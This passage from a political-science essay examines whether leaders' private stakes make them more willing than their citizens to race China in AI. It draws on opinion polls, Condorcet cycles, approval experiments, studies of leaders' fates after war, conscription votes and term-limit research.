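| Afraid of AI and distrustful of the rival | P | R | S |

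Two of the three groups would vote for racing over a settlement, two for a settlement over a pause, and two for a pause over racing. Whatever the country chooses, two thirds of its people would prefer another option. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French philosopher who described it.

A leader who controls the order of the votes can get any result he wants. If he wants to race, he first holds a vote between a settlement and a pause, which the settlement wins, and then a vote between the settlement and racing, which racing wins. If he wants a settlement, he starts with a vote between racing and a pause, which the pause wins, and then holds a vote between the pause and a settlement, which the settlement wins. He can claim a majority mandate in both cases.

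The cycle depends on the distrustful group, which most wants a pause but prefers a race over a settlement. If that group trusted the rival enough to rank a settlement second, the settlement would beat both a pause and a race. Distrust is common, at least in the United States. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

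Voters have shown no cycle on a related domestic question. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June poll in which 1,007 likely American voters compared three policies in pairs. Mandatory safety guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, a temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, and guardrails beat the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute advocates caution, and the options did not include a settlement with China, but the majority ranking is clear, with guardrails first and no regulation last.

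"The nation's interest" therefore still has a usable meaning in some situations. If almost everyone prefers one policy and agrees about the odds, that policy serves the nation's interest however much weight each person gets. If people disagree, the phrase can mean the policy with the highest sum of utilities, as long as that policy is the same under any reasonable set of weights. It can also mean the policy that beats every alternative in a majority vote, if there is one. The 73% figure applies more narrowly, only if the whole country shares in victory and defeat. A leader who claims to race on the nation's behalf should be able to say which meaning he intends.

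### What Americans want

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

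Most respondents also prefer caution when pollsters mention a drawback. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% preferred speed. That question, as reported, named no rival, but *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes one that named China. In that April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

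The same pattern appeared in June 2024, when the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach.

Yet many Americans also want their country to lead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. The share choosing "extremely" or "very" was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. It was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

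However, older people do not seem to want speed regardless of the risk. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred slower and more careful development, compared with 74% of Generation Z. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar combination of views in a September survey of 2,051 adults. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too. An agreement that limited both countries might satisfy these respondents better than limits on the United States alone, though those who insist on staying ahead might reject equal limits.

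### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute put several different choices to the same 1,007 voters in June 2026.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| More safety review of advanced AI, or a focus on helping American companies develop it quickly | 69% to 19% for review |
| Keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage, or giving developers freedom to innovate | 71% to 17% for strategic advantage |
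| Support or oppose working with other countries on shared safety standards | 55% to 26% in support |

A politician could cite the first result to claim that voters want restraint, or the second to claim that they want dominance, but the two questions offered different alternatives. Strategic advantage is popular when the alternative is developers' freedom, but that question didn't test whether voters would give up safety for it. Support is lower for international standards than for safety review, perhaps because the question about standards included the objection that China might continue "developing AI without restrictions".

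Reminding people of a rival can lead some to favor faster AI development. When America's New Majority Project asked respondents to consider China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% favored developing it as quickly as possible, still a minority. The pollster calls this a 14% increase, which would be a rise from 19% if it means percentage points.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment that gave people different messages about an arms race. Most had little effect, but one reduced support for more investment in military AI by 27%. Leaders may therefore be able to move opinion in either direction, but only with some arguments.

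A question can also be too vague to interpret. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 43% expected AI to have a negative impact on "U.S. competition with China", 5% expected a positive one, and 30% were not sure. Some of the 43% may have thought the United States would lose, and they might want to race. Others may have feared that the competition would become more dangerous, and they might want a settlement.

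### Opinion in China and elsewhere

Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than Americans. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports a poll by the communications firm Edelman in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States. The South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) describes similar optimism in a survey by University College London.

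People can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. In an older survey, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 80% of students expected AI to do more good than harm, but 85% thought the government should regulate it. The Jamestown Foundation, which published the full results, notes that the students were less keen on a pause of at least six months than American adults, 51% to 61% of whom supported one in 2023 polls.

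These answers don't show whether the Chinese public would want to race. People who expect great benefits from AI may want it quickly, but they also have more to lose if a conflict destroys those benefits. No Chinese poll seems to have asked people whether they would choose speed or safety, or how much they would risk to beat the United States. Citizens of an autocracy may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes.

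The closest evidence concerns trade. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports a survey of 2,506 mainland adults, who wanted the United States to treat Beijing as an equal. The researchers describe the public as "ready to deal but not back down". If Chinese people felt the same way about AI, they might welcome an equal settlement and reject one that left their country permanently behind.

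Citizens of other countries would also live with the result of a race. The Next Web reports on a Public First poll in countries including Canada, Germany, India and Nigeria, where people trusted models from their own country most. Japan was the most trusted foreign source, the United States was just behind, and opinion on China was split. This suggests some resistance to depending on either the United States or China, but the poll measured trust in models, not willingness to take risks.

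### Approval for an even split

A leader who wants to stay popular has to consider how voters will judge the result. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016) tested how voters do this in a survey of 2,500 American adults in the summer of 2012. Respondents read about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich area of the Arctic to which neither had a clear claim. Some read that the two countries had agreed to divide the area, with an American share that the survey varied at random between 0% and 100%. Others read that the countries had fought, each losing about 1,500 troops, and that one had taken the whole area. All respondents then said whether they approved of the president's handling of the dispute.

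Approval was 29% when the United States got nothing, 80% when it got half, and 66% when it got everything. Gottfried and Trager attribute the peak to people's belief that an even split is fair when there is no reason to favor either side. They found no evidence that voters of either party rewarded a president for getting more than half.

If voters judged AI the same way, a president would lose popularity by turning down an equal split, even if he then won the race. But the same voters could make him reckless if he were offered less than half. Approval at a 40% share was only 51%. A president who took a 50-50 gamble between nothing and half could expect about 55% approval on average, although his country's average share would be only 25%. So he would have a political reason to gamble even if every citizen were risk-averse about wealth.

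Hostile words from the other side made fighting more attractive. The Russian leader proposed negotiations with international participation in one version of the story and threatened to defend Russia's rights on the battlefield in another. The threat raised approval of a victorious war from 28% to 46% and lowered average approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half from 38% to 32%. Without the threat, a president could never expect more approval from war than from a settlement, however likely he was to win. After the threat, he could expect more approval from fighting than from accepting a 20% share if his chance of victory was at least 40%.

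Most of the change came from Democrats, whose approval of a victorious war rose by more than 40 percentage points after the threat. Republican approval stayed at about 55% with or without the threat. A leader who threatens a rival country can therefore turn its more peaceful voters into supporters of a fight. This gives leaders another reason to take a hard line, besides the fact that elections can reward hawks. Private talks reduce the danger. Gottfried and Trager cite President Kennedy, who agreed during the Cuban missile crisis to remove American missiles from Turkey, but only if the Soviet Union kept that part of the deal secret.

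The Arctic story suits an even split because neither country had earned the territory. Gottfried and Trager cite research showing that people think those who put more effort into creating something deserve more of it. Americans might feel that their companies had earned more than half of AI's gains, and Chinese citizens might feel the same about theirs. No division would then seem fair to both publics. Voters may also struggle to tell what counts as an even split when a settlement covers chips, research, military limits and money.

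### What polls cannot show about gambles

An opinion poll about AI mixes what people want with what they expect. Someone who prefers a careful approach may dislike risk, but may also think that the United States would lose a race or that nobody could control the result. Pessimism about winning is common. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

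Suppose a respondent thinks his country has a 40% chance of winning. In the running example, he should choose a settlement whether his utility is logarithmic or linear in resources, because 40% is below both break-even points (73% and 50%, respectively). His answer therefore cannot show whether he is averse to risk. It could do so only if he thought the chance of winning was between 50% and 73%.

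A survey could separate preferences from beliefs by stating the odds. Researchers could describe what each country would get from a settlement, a victory and a defeat, then tell some respondents that the chance of winning was 60% and others that it was 80%. They could compare how many in each group chose racing over settling, then add a 1% or 5% chance of extinction. None of the AI polls described here did this. Gottfried and Trager varied the outcomes but told respondents how the dispute had ended, so they measured approval of the results rather than of the decision to gamble. Voters might judge a president more harshly for losing a gamble than for negotiating the same poor result.

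Polls also don't measure how much each person has at stake. Harsanyi's sum would give more weight to a worker who expected to be ruined if his country lost the AI race than to someone who barely cares, but a poll counts them equally.

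## Statistical studies of what war costs leaders

Going to war is a gamble, and historical records usually show how the war ended and what happened to the leader who chose it. Researchers have used these records to test whether leaders' personal stakes differ by regime and affect what leaders do, as both political bias and selectorate theory assume.

### Who loses office after a defeat

In *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (1995), Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson studied leaders whose countries fought wars between 1816 and 1975, and estimated how long each stayed in office after the war began. Defeat and heavy losses shortened the tenure of every kind of leader. Long experience in office protected autocrats from this more than it protected democrats, and democrats chose wars with a lower risk of defeat. Selectorate theory predicts this pattern.

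Chiozza and Goemans reached a different result in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), which covered leaders at peace as well as those at war. They used a hazard model, which estimates how a leader's risk of losing office changes with circumstances such as a recent defeat. Defeat shortened the tenure of autocrats and of leaders in mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features, but had no statistically significant effect on the tenure of democratic leaders.

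If that is right, selectorate theory is wrong about which leaders have the most to fear from defeat, and democratic leaders have less reason than the theory implies to hold back from an AI race they might lose.

An effect can be real without being statistically significant. Suppose a democratic leader has a 25% chance of losing office in an ordinary year, and defeat raises it to 40%. Among 20 defeated leaders, about eight would lose office instead of five. Even if defeat made no difference, eight or more would lose office by chance about one time in ten, so a study of that size would usually miss the effect. Democracies have lost few wars, and their leaders often lose office in peacetime, which makes any extra danger from defeat hard to detect.

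Voters may also forgive defeats. If democratic leaders start only wars they have good reason to expect to win, their rare defeats will often look like bad luck. Fear of losing office could then restrain these leaders even though few of them lose office after a defeat.

### What happens to leaders after they lose power

*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It records how each leader gained and lost power, and whether he suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving. Researchers can therefore distinguish a prime minister who loses an election from a dictator who flees a coup and ends up much worse off. The one-year limit is meant to exclude punishment for anything a leader did after leaving office. The dataset lists whoever really held power, whatever his title. Rafael Trujillo, for example,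 gave up the presidency of the Dominican Republic in 1938 but continued to rule, so he still counts as its leader.

In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) uses an extended set of 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. He separates regular exits, which follow a country's rules, from irregular ones such as coups, revolts and assassinations. Of the leaders who left regularly, 8% suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. Among the irregular exits, 41% of leaders went into exile, 22% went to prison or house arrest, and 18% died.

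Goemans and colleagues give the example of Wim Kok, who resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre and then took well-paid seats on company boards. Saddam Hussein could expect much worse if he lost power. Goemans and colleagues suggest that studies find little evidence of leaders gambling for resurrection partly because researchers assume that losing office is the worst thing that can happen to a leader.

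Goemans estimates the risks of regular and irregular removal separately and finds that defeat in a war or a lesser international crisis raises only the risk of irregular removal, which usually ends in the leader's punishment. Victory gives leaders little protection. Winston Churchill, Bülent Ecevit of Turkey and George H. W. Bush all won wars and then lost elections, which Goemans attributes to voters' doubts about their handling of the economy.

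Leaders who start a conflict have a lower risk of both regular and irregular removal, and the reduction is larger for irregular removal. One reason may be that war gives a ruler a chance to deal with enemies at home. In 1978, soldiers loyal to Uganda's vice-president revolted against the dictator Idi Amin, and the survivors fled into Tanzania. Amin sent troops after them, which began a war. Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers and concluded that they were mutineers who had been executed and left there to look like battle casualties. The war helped Amin fight his own army for a while, but he lost it and fled into exile in 1979.

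These results do not prove that starting a conflict makes a leader safer. Leaders choose when to fight, and those who feel secure may choose differently from those who expect a coup. Goemans acknowledges this possibility, but his model does not correct for it.

Debs and Goemans build on this evidence in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010). In their model, a leader concedes less to a rival the more the outcome of the dispute affects his hold on office and the more he would suffer after losing it. Suppose a concession would raise a leader's chance of removal by 30 percentage points. His chance of exile, prison or death would then rise by about 2 points if he would leave in a regular way, and by 24 if he would leave irregularly.

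Debs and Goemans find that their model predicts which kinds of autocracy get involved in wars. The model also explains the democratic peace differently from selectorate theory, which attributes it to democratic leaders' fear of defeat. Debs and Goemans argue that these leaders can risk compromising because the outcome of a conflict has relatively little effect on their time in office and they can retire safely.

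In the running example, where citizens race only if the chance of winning is above 0.73, severe punishment can make a leader either more or less willing to race. Suppose he gets no private reward for winning, he does not mind losing office in itself, and exile, prison or death would lower his utility by three units. The table uses Goemans's figures of 8% and 80% for the chance of punishment after removal.

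| How the leader would lose office | Break-even win probability if only defeat leads to removal | Break-even win probability if defeat or settlement leads to removal |
|---|---|---|
| In a regular way | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Irregularly | 0.87 | 0.35 |

A ruler who would lose office irregularly is more cautious than his citizens if he can settle and stay in power. If settling would also remove him from office, he is willing to race with a one-in-three chance of success. In both cases, a leader who can expect a regular exit requires a chance of success fairly close to the 0.73 that citizens require.

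The evidence on leaders' fates therefore supports the idea that leaders have private payoffs, even though it contradicts selectorate theory. Autocrats can lose their freedom or their lives in disputes where most democratic leaders would lose only their jobs. Whether this makes autocrats more willing to race depends mainly on what they expect to happen to them if they settle.

### Dictators who answer to colleagues

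A ruler whom nobody can remove has little to fear from a failed policy. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that insiders can hold the leader to account in some dictatorships but not in others. She classifies autocracies by whether one person dominates and whether the regime is civilian or military, according to *Checks and Balances*, a teaching chapter that uses her data.

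| | One person dominates | An elite constrains the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian regime | Boss | Machine |
| Military regime | Strongman | Junta |

Bosses and strongmen both lead personalist regimes. *Jessica Weeks*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison profile of the researcher, gives Saddam Hussein and Mao Zedong as examples of such dictators.

Weeks compares how often each type of regime starts a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Overall, machines start disputes no more often than democracies do, while the other three types start them more often than machines. This is a problem for theories that divide countries only into democracies and autocracies. A machine's leader answers to a small group, but that group can apparently restrain him if its members are civilians who doubt that force will work.

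Having to answer to others does not restrain a leader if those others are keen to fight. Officers are the main supporters of a junta, and Weeks finds them less sceptical of military force than civilians are. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost to Britain, and replaced its leader within days. His colleagues could clearly punish him for failure, but this did not stop him from risking war.

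Weeks finds in *Dictators at War and Peace* that some autocrats can survive all but the most serious defeats. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another 12 years. This is compatible with Goemans's finding that defeat is dangerous for autocrats, because a personalist ruler can be hard to remove and still face terrible consequences if someone succeeds. If such a ruler had only a 10% chance of irregular removal after a defeat, his chance of exile, prison or death would be 8%, the same as for an elected leader who was certain to lose office after a defeat.

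Private payoffs may explain only part of the difference between regimes. Weeks argues that people who rise to the top of personalist regimes tend to have traits that make them more willing to use force. A ruler who believes that violence usually works may start a war without expecting any special reward from it. A promise of safety or money would do little to restrain him, because he differs from his citizens in his beliefs as well as in what he stands to gain.

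Geography may also explain some of the pattern. Military rule is more likely to emerge and last in countries whose neighbours threaten their territory, and these countries have more reason to fight under any kind of government. Once researchers account for territorial rivalries, they no longer find a clear difference in how often military and civilian party-based dictatorships start disputes.

Personalist rule also seems to affect how states behave when they could develop a dangerous technology. Among countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not, personalist autocracies are more likely to start international conflicts than democracies or other autocracies. This finding is closer to the AI case than most evidence about war, although it concerns whether these states start conflicts and not how fast they develop the weapon.

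### Do democracies choose wars they can win?

Selectorate theory also predicts that democracies start only wars they expect to win and then fight hard. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), found that democracies had won nearly all the wars they started since 1816 and about two thirds of those in which another country attacked them. Autocracies had a much worse record. Reiter and Stam argue that democracies win because elected leaders choose their wars carefully and democracies' soldiers fight better. They found little evidence that democracies win by devoting more resources to the war, which counts against the theory's prediction about effort.

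Alexander Downes's *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009) disputed the result. Reiter and Stam had left out draws and had classified countries that joined a war after it began as either initiators or targets. When Downes included draws and put the joiners in a separate category, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Reiter and Stam defended their findings in a published exchange with him.

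Leaving out draws is a serious problem when judging how careful leaders are. A president who starts a war expecting to win and ends up in a long stalemate has misjudged his chances, so counting only wins and losses makes him look more careful than he was. An AI race could easily end without a clear winner, so Downes's version is the better guide here.

Downes also examined Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. Johnson and his advisers seriously doubted they could win, but he feared that losing South Vietnam to communism would damage him politically and endanger his domestic programme. In the terms of the running example, he faced a private loss from settling. Debs and Goemans associate this position mainly with autocrats, but the case shows that an elected leader can face it too, although Johnson risked his political standing rather than prison or death.

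### Legislators with sons of draft age

All these studies compare leaders or countries that differ in many ways. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) comes closer to an experiment. It compares members of the US Congress who voted on conscription between 1917 and 1974, some with sons of draft age and others with daughters of the same age. A child's sex is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise vote alike.

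The researchers collected family records for 2,287 legislators and used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft. Legislators with a draft-age son supported conscription in 56% of votes, compared with 63% for those who had only a draft-age daughter. The researchers estimate that a draft-age son reduced support by 7 to 11 percentage points, after adjusting for the number of children and sons and, in some versions, for the vote, party and age. The true effect may be larger, because some daughters probably had husbands of draft age.

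The age limits changed from vote to vote, which made two further comparisons possible. The first was between votes by the same legislators as their children entered or left the draft-age range, so fixed ideological differences between legislators cannot explain the result. The reduction in support was 6 to 11 points. In the second, support was about 19 points higher among legislators whose only son was just above the upper age limit than among those whose only son was just below it. Whether a daughter was above or below that limit made no difference.

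Legislators' support for conscription rose by about 12.5 points within a year of their youngest son passing the age limit, although the margin of error is wide. Self-interest explains this recovery better than new information does. If a legislator had opposed conscription because having a son at risk taught him what war does to families and changed his mind about the public interest, he should have continued to oppose it after his son became too old, since other people's sons were still at risk.

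McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man registered for the draft had only a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, though families also feared injury and other lasting harm. Yet having a son at risk had about as much effect on a legislator's vote as belonging to the president's party. The researchers estimate that if every legislator had had a son at risk, 30 of the 88 votes won by supporters of conscription would have gone the other way, including a 1971 vote against withdrawing from Southeast Asia.

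This is the best causal evidence for Kant's claim that people are more willing to choose war if others bear its costs. It also shows that elections do not remove the problem, since all these legislators answered to voters. But the votes concerned how to raise an army, not whether to declare war, and members of Congress share responsibility with hundreds of colleagues. A president or dictator who decides alone might feel more responsible or have more ways to protect his son.

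A personal stake in a war does not always bring a leader closer to his voters. Having draft-age sons made legislators more cautious during both the First World War and the Cold War, but whether voters wanted that caution depended on the war. Conscription was popular during the First World War, and these legislators were less likely to win re-election. By the Cold War it had become unpopular, and that disadvantage had disappeared.

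McGuirk and colleagues studied only a democracy, but they cite Benzell and Cooke (2021), who found that family ties between European monarchs contributed to a decline in the frequency of war. Apparently monarchs, too, were less willing to fight when they had relatives on the other side.

### From wars to an AI race

The finding about sons probably applies to incentives in general, but an AI race would not put the same pressure on leaders. A race needs engineers, chips and electricity, so no legislator has to vote to send his child into danger. A small risk of extinction for everyone's children is less personal and immediate than a draft that threatens a legislator's own son by a particular date. The evidence therefore suggests that legislators will be less cautious about an AI race than they were about conscription, unless they have a comparable personal reason to fear it.

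The link between defeat and coups is less likely to carry over to AI. Goemans explains that a defeat shows everybody at once that the leader has failed, so plotters can expect others to join them. Defeat also gives officers a motive, because a defeated army often faces reorganisation and its commanders may lose their careers. If a country falls a few months further behind in AI every year, there is no single moment when everybody sees the failure, and the researchers it disappoints have no troops with which to stage a coup.

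A settlement, by contrast, is signed by the ruler on a known date, so hardliners who think he has given too much away know when to act and whom to blame. For some autocrats, signing an agreement could therefore be more dangerous than slowly losing the race. If settling lowered a ruler's utility by one unit and a gradual defeat carried no extra penalty, his break-even win probability in the running example would fall from 0.73 to 0.28.

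An AI race could also end suddenly, with the winner able to overthrow governments at will. Foreign forces directly removed only 43 of the 478 leaders in Goemans's data who lost office irregularly, or about 9%. That share is low because invasions have been costly in lives and money, but a country with overwhelming AI superiority might be able to remove a rival ruler with much smaller losses. A ruler who expected this would have far more to lose from defeat than past wars suggest. That would give him good reason to settle if he trusted the rival to keep its word, and otherwise to race.

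Wars also differ from an AI race in how they begin. A leader who starts a war can choose the time and place, which may be why leaders who start conflicts keep office longer than those who are attacked. The AI race between the United States and China is already under way, so neither country's leader can choose when it begins. Each can choose whether to speed up, slow down or negotiate, but no dataset on wars records decisions of that kind.

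Goemans and colleagues re-examined 122 international crises between countries that had clashed before. An earlier settlement made compromise more likely if the two leaders had previously dealt with each other, but not if both leaders were new. Half of all leaders in the Archigos data held power for less than two years. An AI settlement meant to last for decades would therefore have to survive many changes of leader, and the crisis data suggest that when both leaders are new, they may not feel bound by what their predecessors agreed.

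## Statistical studies of leaders' age, tenure and term limits

Having little time left in power, as under a term limit, does not by itself make a leader reckless or careful. In the running example, a leader who would privately gain one unit of utility from winning and lose three from defeat races if his chance of winning is above 0.74. If he has only a few years left, and this shrinks everything at stake for him to a fifth, the threshold stays at 0.74 because his possible gains and losses shrink in the same proportion.

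The figure changes if only some of his stakes shrink. It falls to 0.45 if his private reward for winning is a place in history, which he values as much as ever. It rises to 0.89 if the reward would arrive only after his death but defeat would remove him at once.

A leader's age does not determine how many years he has left in office, since an old leader may have many and a young president may have none. The time a leader has already served also matters, because it affects how loyal his supporters are.

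### How long rule makes supporters loyal

Valenzuela Correa and Smith assume that a new leader doesn't yet know which of his supporters he likes and trusts. As he finds out, he replaces those he dislikes. The leader probably likes a supporter who has survived several of these purges, so that supporter can expect to keep his place and his private rewards.

Suppose an autocrat likes only one in ten of his possible supporters, and each year has an even chance of recognising each supporter he dislikes. In his first year, each supporter has a 55% chance of keeping his place. After five years the chance is 89%, and after ten it is over 99%. A democratic leader needs too many supporters to be so selective. If he likes half of them, the chance starts at 75% and rises much less.

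The table applies this to the leaders who divide a budget of 100 among public goods, private rewards and effort in a contest with another country. The last column gives peacetime figures.

| Leader | Supporter's chance of keeping his place | Spending on contest effort | Supporter's extra benefit compared with a new leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coalition, new | 55% | 20 | 0 |
| Small coalition, after 10 years | Over 99% | 8 | 13.0 |
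| Large coalition, new | 75% | 49 | 0 |
| Large coalition, after 10 years | Over 99% | 48 | 0.2 |

Supporters of an autocrat who has ruled for ten years would lose a great deal by replacing him, so he can disappoint them and stay in office. He also spends less on the contest, because private rewards now buy more loyalty. If this applies to AI, an established autocrat might be quicker than a new one to reject a settlement but put less money into the race that follows. The prediction about spending, like selectorate theory's other predictions about effort, assumes that victory benefits everyone and not mainly the leader's coalition.

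*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2024) finds that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they rule, and that private rewards make up a growing share of what they provide. A long-serving ruler may therefore be less likely than a new one to share the gains from AI with the public.

### A dispute as a gamble with office

Valenzuela Correa and Smith use two cases to show that a dispute makes both very good and very bad results more likely for the leader. Israel's prime minister Menachem Begin ordered an airstrike on an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before the 1981 election, and his party narrowly came first. Britain's Anthony Eden tried to regain control of the Suez Canal in 1956, failed and resigned.

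Suppose a leader's performance varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1, and a dispute doubles that standard deviation to 2 without changing the average. His cushion is how far his performance can fall below average before his supporters remove him. A leader with a negative cushion survives only if he performs better than his average.

| Leader's cushion | Chance of removal without a dispute | Chance of removal with a dispute |
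|---|---|---|
| 6 (established autocrat) | Almost zero | 0.1% |
| 1.5 (fairly secure democrat) | 7% | 23% |
| −1.5 (leader about to fall) | 93% | 77% |

Entering the dispute adds 16 percentage points to the democrat's risk of removal, so he enters only if he personally values doing so at 16% or more of what office is worth to him. For the autocrat, the threshold is only about 0.1%. Entering raises the falling leader's chance of staying in office by 16 points, so he will enter even if he somewhat dislikes the idea, a behavior known as gambling for resurrection.

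In this model, long rule removes the penalty an autocrat faces for following his private wishes, but it doesn't give him a private reason to race. It might also protect him if he signed a settlement that hardliners hated, which would be dangerous for a newer ruler. His own preferences therefore matter more the longer he rules, whether he wants dominance or an agreement.

### Disputes started by new and long-serving leaders

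To test the model, Valenzuela Correa and Smith followed 3,206 leaders of 178 countries month by month from 1840 to 2014. They counted a country as a democracy if it scored above 7 on a scale from −10 to 10, and recorded when each leader entered a militarised dispute. Democratic and non-democratic leaders started disputes at similar rates when they first took office, but the rates then diverged.

The table uses their estimates to calculate how the odds changed over ten years, with 1 representing a leader's odds on taking office.

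| Event | Non-democracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting any militarised dispute | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Starting a dispute that turned violent | 1.68 | 0.57 |

After ten years, a non-democratic leader had about twice a democratic leader's odds of starting a dispute, and about three times the odds of starting a violent one. Disputes were still rare, with a chance of at most two or three per cent in any month.

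The increase among autocrats is better established than the decrease among democrats. When Valenzuela Correa and Smith control for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected the whole world in a given year, the autocratic trend in starting disputes remains statistically significant, but the democratic trend does not. They also find no clear trend among democracies since 1945. Their theory predicts a roughly constant rate in democracies, so these results do little to weaken it.

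Their other tests give the theory less support. Under the theory, long-serving autocrats should attract more challenges from abroad because they put less effort into disputes, but the evidence for this is weak. An approaching election has no reliable effect on whether democratic leaders enter disputes. This may be because it makes leaders who expect to win less likely to enter them and leaders who expect to lose more likely to. The researchers could not separate the two groups because they had no measure of what each leader expected.

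The increase among autocrats also appears to end. The estimates imply that their odds of starting a dispute peak after about 11 years and are only 1.2 times those of a new leader by year 20. Valenzuela Correa and Smith expect leaders to take up the issues they care about most first. That would give them less reason to start disputes later, which could explain the decline. Daehee Bak, another political scientist, divides an autocrat's rule into a struggle for power, a period of consolidation and a loss of power, and argues that conflict is most likely in the middle period. Few rulers last 20 years, however, so the estimates for later years are uncertain.

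Leaders who last may also have been different from the start. Suppose half of all new autocrats are bold and start a dispute in 20% of years, while the other half are cautious and do so in 4%, for an average of 12%. If bold leaders are better at crushing their opponents, four fifths of those still in power after ten years might be bold. The average would then be about 17%, an increase of 40%, although no leader had changed. Allowing for differences between countries does not solve this problem, because one country can have both bold and cautious leaders. The average could also fall with time in power, if bold leaders tend to be removed early.

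### Leaders who cannot run again

A leader who is barred from running again cannot be restrained by fear of losing the next election. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) combined data on conflicts with records of term limits in 177 countries between 1816 and 2001. Two democracies whose leaders could both run again were less likely to fight each other than two autocracies, or a democracy and an autocracy. This difference disappeared if either leader faced a binding term limit. In pairs of democracies with two-term limits, conflict was more likely in a leader's second term than in the first.

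*Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, by Conconi and colleagues (2017), bases its explanation on Kant's argument that rulers do not bear the full cost of war. Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100. A surprise attack gains the attacker 30 and costs it 20, but the countries then fight every year without either winning, at a cost of 20 a year each. The leader bears only half of these costs.

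An attack brings citizens a net gain of 10 in the first year and a loss of 20 in every later year. For the leader, the gain is 20 and each later loss is 10. If both value each year half as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 20 for the citizens and 10 for the leader, so the attack leaves the citizens 10 worse off and the leader 10 better off. He will keep the peace if voters would remove him for attacking and his future in office is worth more than 10 to him, but in his last term he has no future in office to lose.

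The restraint can disappear from an AI race in the same way. The leader in the example at the start of this section needed a 0.74 chance of winning because he would lose three units if defeated. If that whole loss came from voters removing him, he would need only a 0.50 chance in his final term.

*War and the Re-election Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2012) studied 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000 and found that entering a final term made a leader over 50% more likely to start a conflict. Recessions also made conflict more likely, but not when a term limit applied. A leader who cannot run again has less to fear from a failed war, but also less reason to start one to distract voters from the economy. Similarly, a president in his final term might be less afraid of losing an AI race and less tempted to continue a hopeless one to save his career.

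These results have the same weakness as those on tenure. Leaders who reach a second term have already won re-election, so they may differ from leaders who served only one. Valenzuela Correa and Smith also cite a contrary study by Philip Potter, which found that US involvement in international crises declined the longer a president had served.

A term limit may also weaken a leader in negotiations. Conconi and colleagues cite research by Kyle Haynes, who found that presidents barred from re-election were less effective in crisis bargaining. A rival might wait for the next president instead of making concessions to one who is about to leave.

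### Older leaders and war

The evidence on age is contradictory. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. In general, older leaders were more likely to start militarised disputes and to escalate them. The effect of age was largest in regimes between democracy and autocracy. In personalist regimes, the risk of conflict instead fell with the ruler's age, compared with other types of regime.

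A later project on the backgrounds of more than 2,400 leaders also found that older leaders were more likely to start wars, according to a review in War on the Rocks. Other risk factors included coming to power in a coup or after fighting in a rebellion, and having served in the military without seeing combat.

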